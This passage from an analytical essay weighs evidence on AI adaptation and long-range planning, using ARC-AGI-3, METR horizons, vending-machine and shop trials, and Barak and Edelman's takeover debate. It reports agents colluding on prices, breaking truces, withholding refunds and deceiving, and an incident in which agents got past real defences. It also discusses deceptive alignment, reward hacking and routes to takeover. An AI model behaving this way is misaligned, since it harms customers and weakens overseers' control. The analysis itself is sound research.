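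With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. So in the Standard test, it mostly lacked access to what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had similarly reported in July that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the company's scores. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, when no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

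ADAPTATION is a claim about deployed systems, which include a harness, so the Provider Adapter score is arguably more relevant here, even though the Standard score is better for comparing models.

ARC Prize's account of how Astra played also supports the idea that it was learning a model of each game. Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In another test, it could write and run programs while playing a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for guards on patrol routes. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

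With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

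There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, developers may have prepared their models for this kind of test. The foundation suspects this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. Second, the foundation found that specialised help may not transfer from one game to another. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter isn't specialised in this way, as it only manages memory.

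The other reason is that the games are much simpler and more predictable than the world. Nothing happens until the player acts, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. In the van example, this would mean that the driver starts without a map and has to draw one, but no bridge closes while he is working out the route. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can build a model of something new, but it hardly tests whether the system notices that a model it already relies on has gone out of date.

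### Tasks that take people hours

Software work tests feedback correction and replanning. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else. It already knows how programming works, so it rarely needs to learn a new world model from scratch.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises performance on such tasks as a time horizon. It first measures how long skilled people take to complete each task. Then it fits a curve to each AI system's results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

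P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. In METR's original study, the horizon at 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as the horizon at 50 per cent.

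A 12-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour in a task, which an AI system usually completes much faster. METR (2026) explicitly rejects the common reading that the AI system can work alone for 12 hours.

Less orderly tasks are a better test of adaptation. METR's original study listed 16 features that make a task "messy", including an environment that changes on its own, mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. On one of METR's main sets of tasks, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

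Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation in success, but the messiness score combines 16 features, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a changing environment. The test tasks were also not very messy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs are messier than its tasks and that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

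However, the original study found that AI systems were improving at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Messiness therefore seems to delay success on tasks of a given length. This finding may not hold for tasks with messiness scores above 8.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few long tasks, and it reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours and that none takes longer than 30 hours. If a system succeeds at most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half lies near or beyond the edge of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Even within the range, estimates are often uncertain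 by a factor of two in both directions.

*How to game the METR plot* illustrates how much a model's measured time horizon can depend on a few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60 per cent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed at every task that takes two to four hours. According to the critique, only 14 tasks fall in a crucial part of the range. Having so few tasks is a good reason to doubt precise claims about particular models, but it could hardly explain a rise in the horizon from one hour to twelve.

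### Running a business

The agent with the mug shop has several real counterparts. Most come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and actual businesses. Making a profit is a broader goal than winning a game, and running a business requires all three of the harder abilities. The agent has to adjust prices when sales fall, find another supplier when one proves unreliable, and learn what its customers want.

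Andon Labs' first simulation, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), had an agent stock and manage a vending machine. Some runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made more money than the human baseline. But although each step was very simple, performance often got worse over time, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

In one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had, so it failed to restock the machine. It only needed to check for the delivery again later, but it concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. According to The Decoder, breakdowns typically started with a mistake like this about the state of the business, and the agent then got stuck in a loop or gave up. Breakdowns happened regardless of how much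 text the model could consider at once.

Later models do much better in a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its average final balance across five runs. AI Engineer (2026) lists a run at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks it covers at 175 or fewer. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had ended with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182.

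Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, so the record is less than a fifth of that. This suggests that current agents recover well enough to stay in business for the simulated year but miss most of the available profit.

These scores also reflect more than competence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessor, but colluded less on prices and showed none of the deceptive behaviour of some earlier models. It may have earned less partly because of scruples and partly because it defended itself less well against adversarial agents. A model with a low balance may therefore have found a profitable plan and declined to use it.

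Trials with real goods have gone less well than the simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a version of Claude, named Claudius, ran in the company's office lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After these changes, the shop rarely had a losing week.

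Anthropic considered this insistence on procedure one of the most effective changes. Procedures are branches of a plan prepared in advance, and people wrote these after seeing what went wrong in the first phase. Some of the improvement therefore came from human learning. Anthropic changed the procedures and the models at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. It forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna then contacted its new employees and got one of them to come in at the last minute. Luna recovered by finding another way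 to staff the opening, though it had caused the problem itself.

By September, the $100,000 budget had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers and little worth buying. The loss is weak evidence about Luna's ability to adapt. Rent is $7,500 a month, and if it comes out of the same budget, five months' rent would account for nearly all of the loss. Luna also started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available at the time. The founders never expected the shop to make much money, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that they thought a profit within three months unlikely.

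AI Village, a project of the nonprofit AI Digest, has set agents less commercial goals. It gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. In its first month, in spring 2025, the agents chose a charity and raised about $2,000. Their next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. They eventually held the event in a San Francisco park, with a human volunteer as host, and 23 people came. Viewers could send the agents messages for part of this time, so the results are partly due to the audience. The results are also more than a year old, and developers have since replaced all the models involved.

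### Planning or remembering

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models only appear to plan. On his account, they retrieve and modify plans from their training data, an approach that would fail in the unfamiliar situations where adaptation matters most.

His group tested this with Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. The prompt supplies all the rules, so the puzzle tests planning from a given world model, without feedback or unexpected changes. The researchers then made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which they renamed everything, so that picking up a block became "attack" and one block being on top of another became "craves". The logic stayed the same, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions.

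Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary language models solved more than half of a set of standard planning puzzles, but fewer than 5 per cent when the terms in the puzzles were renamed. This was good evidence that the models relied heavily on familiar words. They also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8 per cent of the standard puzzles and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. On standard puzzles that required at least 20 steps, it solved only about 24 per cent.

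A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a respected planning program, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems as LAMA. Renaming still lowered every language model's score, but by less than earlier studies had found.

ARC-AGI-3 is in one respect a stricter test than Mystery Blocksworld, because it gives the player neither familiar names nor the rules. Astra's results are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only adapt plans they have seen. All of the evidence fits the weaker claim that familiarity still helps, which would also explain why an agent might be much better at repairing software than at choosing stock for a shop.

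In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose a way around this weakness. They pair a language model with separate programs that check its plans and send back the errors. Such a system could satisfy ADAPTATION even if Kambhampati is right about the language model inside it. However, its designers would need a reliable checker, and none exists for questions such as whether San Francisco needs another candle shop.

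### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but an agent whose weights stay fixed can keep what it learns only as text to reread. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

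In one of the business trials, an AI store manager called Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In another, at an Andon Labs café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, competently arranged electricity, permits and accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). A member of Andon Labs' staff attributed this to limited memory, because Mona could no longer take an old order into account once it fell outside the text the model could process.

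Much of this comes from defects in the system around the model. A stock list would have prevented the mistake with the gloves, just as Claudius did better once it could see what it had paid for things. Better memory can also make a large difference. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with one ARC-AGI-3 harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, though this is the vendor's own figure.

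This reply works well for facts but less well for skill. An ARC-AGI-3 game is short enough for a compressed record to hold nearly everything that matters. A shopkeeper's sense of which customers will come back is harder to write down, and after a year the notes would be too long to read before each decision. Someone would also have to notice when an old note was no longer true. Better memory has clearly answered part of Patel's objection, but the trials so far can't show how much of it would remain over a longer period.

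How well AI systems adapt depends on feedback as well as memory. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that reasoning models automate work reliably only where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check whether they are right. Astra's success with unfamiliar games casts doubt on the first condition but not on the second, because a game shows clearly when a level is complete. A shop's bank balance is just as exact, but it provides feedback late and combines the effects of many decisions with those of the weather.

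### How much people still help

An agent that calls for help whenever its plan fails replans only in a limited sense. By this standard, the business agents are far from independent. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also thought Luna was a decent manager. Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed a lot of human support, partly to stock the shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

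AI research is probably a favorable test for AI systems, because developers know the work and have strong reasons to automate it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores were rising quickly.

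Neither finding shows that agents can't replan. A researcher may have intervened to rescue the agent, or because she had changed her mind about what she wanted. Agents could also be improving steadily elsewhere even if the trend on one company's tasks is flat. But both results are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse where success is hard to score, and they are a good reason not to treat a score of 99.9 per cent on a set of games as a measure of how well a system would handle a job. There is good evidence that the deficit is shrinking in games, software and simulated businesses, but much less in research and real shops.

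### From hours to months

There is now strong evidence that the best AI systems can adapt during tasks that take a person several hours. They can learn unfamiliar rules, test their understanding and change course when something fails, at least if the rules don't change and success is easy to recognise. On a test designed to resist preparation, scores rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months.

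The evidence is weaker for longer periods. A simulated year of running vending machines consists of a few thousand messages, in a market whose rules the designers set. Real trials have lasted for months, but people kept stepping in, and in Project Vend they also changed the models, tools and instructions. These trials therefore don't show how the original agent would have coped alone.

Adapting is harder against opponents, because they change their own plans in response to the agent's. In the Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can trade with and email each other. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a round in July 2026 with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5 came second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200.

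Opus 5 made and broke agreements much more often than its rivals. It broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. The models clearly took their competitors into account when they planned, but it is less clear that this made them better at business, and all of them faced other AI agents with similar weaknesses.

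People have easily exploited AI agents that run vending machines. Anthropic's staff convinced one, Claudius, without evidence, that their colleagues had voted for a particular name for its AI manager. Claudius then announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters got another vending-machine agent to give away its whole stock. Anthropic suspects that its agents often made such mistakes because they had been trained to be helpful, and so acted like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the problem comes partly from the agents' dispositions, and developers might fix that part without making the agents better at planning.

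These opponents were mostly trying to get snacks, and Anthropic noticed its own staff gradually losing interest. A business rival, or an owner trying to regain control of an agent, would have more at stake and could keep changing tactics for months. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got past real defences, but they did so within days. None of the business trials shows whether an agent could keep a plan working for months against people who were studying it and could change its tools, its budget or the model itself.

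## Whether an unpredictable world limits strategic planning

A plan that has to work for months depends on prices, laws and people that will change in ways nobody can foresee. If the world is unpredictable enough, even a far more intelligent system might plan hardly better than a person that far ahead. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), used this idea to argue that loss of control is less likely than many people fear. They expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted that it would gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy.

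### Short-term and long-term systems

In the essay, a system has a goal if the simplest explanation of what it has done is that it is pursuing that goal. A goal is long-term if it requires planning over long periods and around many other agents, as taking over the world would. Winning a chess game is short-term, and so is designing the cheapest bridge that can carry a given load, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. By contrast, nobody can be confident that a ten-year company strategy is good until the company has tried it. The shop agent's goal of profit is long-term, unless the owner breaks it up into tasks such as writing next week's advertisement.

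Barak and Edelman think humans would lose control of AI only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They consider the second necessary because otherwise a hostile AI would have to defeat people who have powerful AIs with short-term goals, which can find security holes, write software and monitor other systems.

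Most of the essay argues against the second hypothesis, mainly by claiming that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon gets longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for later dates until neither does better than a seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect a similar pattern in business and politics. They also suggest that people could extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, or have it explain its reasoning to a simpler checker, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

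### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

In one thought experiment, two firms compete. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser at the first firm might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human executive could understand the reasoning and check whether market share rose.

The AI chief executive would instead choose strategies that resemble a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The board would have to trust the AI without seeing measurable progress along the way. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies are much use in business, because chance events would soon make most of the tree irrelevant. They also doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly. In business trials so far, agents have forgotten to schedule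 staff and ordered thousands of rubber gloves, which gives boards little reason to trust them that far.

However, an AI chief executive could be attractive without incomprehensible strategies, because it could make ordinary decisions more cheaply or at any hour. One reader of the essay replied that long-term systems might be only mildly more powerful, as if they had 50 per cent more computing power, and that this could be enough for almost everyone to adopt them. The second hypothesis may therefore be stronger than the argument needs. A modest advantage would not let an AI overpower people, but it could lead them to give long-term systems a great deal of responsibility.

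### What the Swedish test scores can bear

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence, citing cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives average scores for several occupations, in standard deviations above the mean, along with annual earnings.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
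| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

The leaders generally scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

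The scores show that Swedish companies and voters don't choose leaders mainly by this ability, but not how much better a company would do with a cleverer chief executive. Universities select future doctors largely by academic results, whereas boards and voters also look for experience, charm and connections, so doctors could score higher even if intelligence were just as useful to executives. The executives' scores rise with the size of the company, which suggests that intelligence matters in these jobs. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data, found that scores also rise with company assets and pay, although the effect wasn't very large.

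Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably already hire cleverer ones if it helped. This assumes boards can tell who would do better, but Barak and Edelman also remark that people disagree even about how good existing chief executives are. These scores also all fall within the human range, so they don't show what would happen if an executive could read every contract in the company within hours.

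### How quickly a forecast runs out

The argument for diminishing returns is stronger without the Swedish data. Barak and Edelman present it as a sketch of a curve and don't claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict technical sense. But the mathematics of chaotic systems shows how severely unpredictability could limit planning.

Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of a system with a small error ε₀, and that the error grows exponentially at a rate λ. After a time t it is

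ε(t) = ε₀ e^(λt).

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ, it lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

Suppose the error doubles every day, so that λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If the forecaster can tolerate a thousandfold growth in the error, the forecast lasts ln 1,000 / ln 2, or about 10 days. If she buys instruments that are a thousand times more accurate, the error can grow a millionfold before it matters, but the forecast lasts only about 20 days. To reach 30 days, she would need instruments a thousand times more accurate again.

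This is why Edward Lorenz, who discovered the "butterfly effect" in weather models, concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* cites his conclusion in arguing against relying on AI predictions in strategy. Better measurement and more computing power can reduce ε₀, but λ depends on the system being forecast. A planner can sometimes reduce λ by changing the system. For example, the shop agent could sign a contract that fixes the price of mugs for a year, so it would no longer need to predict that price.

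Some things a strategist cares about don't behave like the weather. A reader of Barak and Edelman objected that economic growth and technological progress have continued for a long time without settling into random variation around an average. Barak answered that such trends can be separated from the noise, and a fairly simple rule then predicts the trend about as well as anything can. His answer preserves the diminishing returns only if the simple rule is as good as the best possible forecast.

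Evidence from human forecasters suggests that skill can extend the forecasting horizon. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the example with daily doubling, no realistic improvement in measurement would extend the horizon by 240 days.

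### Measuring again instead of predicting further

The main reply to the argument is that planners can use feedback. Suppose an agent measures the same system, in which errors double daily, every morning with the original instruments. The error is ε₀ after each measurement and 2ε₀ just before the next, which is a five-hundredth of what the agent can tolerate. If the agent can also correct whatever it finds, it can keep the system near its target indefinitely. It can do this without the 20-day forecast and without knowing on the first day what it will do on the twentieth.

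The shop agent can't know what people will buy in March, but it can order small batches and reorder what sells. Its forecast only has to stay accurate enough until it can see the results and act on them. If sales figures arrive weekly, the forecast error grows 128-fold between reports, which is still tolerable, but if they take ten days, it grows 1,024-fold and the agent is just too late.

Feedback helps least when signals are slow. If a shop sells cheap mugs, it can ruin its reputation a year before the damage shows in its sales figures. Feedback also fails when a step is irreversible. An agent that signs a ten-year lease has to rely on its forecast for the whole term, however often it checks local conditions. And feedback alone doesn't show which distant goal is worth a temporary loss. A van that always moved closer to its customer could never take a ring road that first led away from them.

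Opponents who adapt are a further problem because they respond to each correction the agent makes. They can also act between measurements or falsify what the agent observes. An attempt to take control from people would involve most of these difficulties at once, since people would fight back and a failed attempt might get the system shut down for good. Feedback is therefore a much better answer to the objection when the task is running a business than when it is a takeover.

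But unpredictability doesn't automatically favour the people who supervise an AI system, because they face the same limits. They can't forecast its behaviour years ahead, so they too depend on noticing problems and correcting them in time. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only days after the intrusion, although it had plenty of short-term AI available.

### Takeover without superior long-range planning

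Several readers of Barak and Edelman's essay accepted that AI might have little advantage in long-range planning but argued that people could still lose control. An AI with ordinary strategic ability could make simple plans and rely on its superior short-term skills, such as engineering or hacking. On this view, the second hypothesis isn't necessary for people to lose control, because the system would need a long-term goal but not an exceptional long-term strategy.

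Another reply described how long-term goals could arise even if developers wanted only short-term work. Suppose a company rewards a coding system when its software appears to work, which also rewards it for hiding faults. If the company finds some of these faults months later and trains the system against them, the system may become honest. It may instead learn to care about what people will find out months later, in which case the correction has given it a longer-term goal. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance of a significant problem of this general kind if developers kept using similar methods.

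The same commenter raised a second possibility, sometimes called deceptive alignment. A system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well on short-term tasks, because training might change its goal if it performed poorly. Developers could then learn little from good performance about which goal the system had. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes.

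Edelman objected to the first mechanism mainly because it requires companies to ignore a danger they have been warned about. He compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee or shoddy accounting, which businesses take serious steps to avoid because they suffer the damage themselves. Another participant thought that society would suffer most of the damage, as it does with carbon emissions, and that companies would train away the visible symptoms. Edelman considered deceptive alignment plausible but speculative, and argued that it would have to occur extremely consistently to establish the second hypothesis. He is right about the hypothesis, but a few deceptive systems could still do serious harm if people couldn't tell which ones they were.

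People's short-term AI may also be less dependable than the essay assumes. One critic pointed out that goals such as keeping a computer network secure are hard to specify, so people may struggle to give their tools the right goal. Barak answered that hacking is unusually well specified, because security researchers already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and he expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. He has a good case for software, but few other areas have a comparable catalogue.

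### Which assumptions about training have dated

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through mathematical problems, write software and carry out tasks with many steps. In 2022, before these advances, Barak and Edelman wrote that the method had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings.

The essay also gave a theoretical reason for pessimism. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent after 100 steps but about 0.004 per cent after 1,000, so the system would almost never receive a signal to learn from.

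The arithmetic is still correct, but p isn't fixed. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of human text makes fewer hopeless moves than a system that starts from nothing, and it can often recover from a mistake by reading the error message. If p falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to 37 per cent. Developers can also restart a programming task as often as they like, much as a chess program can return to an earlier position.

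Barak and Edelman were right that this is much harder in the rest of the world. Nobody can run a company for ten years, reset the economy and try again. Their doubts are therefore still somewhat justified for long projects with slow results, but no longer for software tasks that take a person a day.

They also thought that short-term training would by default produce systems that pursue short-term objectives. In their example, a coding system that writes its own future tests would not accept a low reward now to get higher ones later, because training rewards each task separately. This is less reassuring when training tasks are longer, though a task of several hours is still very different from a ten-year strategy. The Hugging Face incident also showed that a system can get dangerously out of control without a long-term goal.

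### People with AI as the rival

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the comparison with AI-assisted people further. They argue that control is a question of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

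They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. A company can give an agent only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses some threshold. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving its design. The shop agent won't get a higher spending limit by becoming better at choosing mugs, although it might get one by persuading the owner.

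*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that the comparison is true almost by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in "people with AI". In chess, teams of a person and a computer once beat computers playing alone, but according to the critique, the person became useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks. The critique responds with the example of protein structure prediction, where human methods had reached about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90.

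The critique is persuasive about skill, because a person who approves every suggestion the AI makes adds nothing to the quality of the decisions. But she can still refuse one, which matters for control even if her own suggestions would be worse. As the AI gets better, though, she gives up more by refusing, and she may no longer be able to tell which suggestions to refuse.

The two sides are closer about the next few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written jointly with proponents of a much faster scenario, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed that AI would probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028. They also agreed that, through at least 2029, AI would still fail at some routine tasks and be unsuitable where very high reliability is essential.

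Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In both cases, they think people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that no amount of skill can predict. The critique disputes the second prediction by citing an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most of its debates with people. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment hardly tests the prediction.

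### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting provides much better evidence, and the results have changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems by 20 points head-to-head in the second quarter of 2025, a bigger margin than in any of the previous three quarters. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professionals were still ahead in February 2026 and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

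ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

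By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported.

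The claim of parity is weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared current AI systems with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, a problem the institute acknowledges and plans to fix with a new round this autumn. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, and that none of the 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price by August. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that neither the AI nor the superforecasters could add much to the information already in the market price.

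A human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies takes a middle position in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He regards the recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests, but he no longer thinks AI is far behind. He thinks its main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia. Good human forecasters already use AI too, so it is becoming hard to say who would count as an unaided human in this contest.

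Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. How long it holds depends on how much forecasts can still improve. Daniel Reeves suspects the answer is very little. He co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and box office takings. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep their games unpredictable, and he puts the chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent.

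Even so, Alexander's rough estimates of the possible gain are modest. He estimates that if a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 per cent. That would hardly make a single high-stakes gamble safe, but a planner with a 54 per cent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent bets at even odds would finish ahead about 99 per cent of the time. Small advantages in prediction therefore help most when an agent makes many reversible decisions, which is also when feedback works best.

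Planning requires more than these tournaments test. A planner needs to know what would happen *if* it took some action, usually over a longer period than most tournament questions cover. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

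AI developers can give a system only the information available on some past date and let it practise predicting events whose outcomes they already know. This gives forecasting something like the reset button that Barak and Edelman thought the real world lacked. But this method can't show what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. To study that, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one decision and replay the game from there.

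## Whether the goal stays fixed while the plan changes

A plan that takes months needs a goal that lasts for months. Suppose the shop agent is excellent at finding suppliers and customers, but pursues profit in January, collects rare teapots in February and tries to win a design award in March. It could easily waste all the owner's money, but each month's work would partly undo the last. If the owner locked it out of the bank account in April, it might no longer be pursuing the goal it had needed the money for.

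The argument therefore needs GOAL as well as ADAPTATION. A system whose aims keep changing may do harm, but it does not work consistently towards one outcome. How long an aim has to last depends on the harm. A few days were enough for the intrusion at Hugging Face, but stopping people from taking back control would probably take much longer.

### Persistence as part of competence

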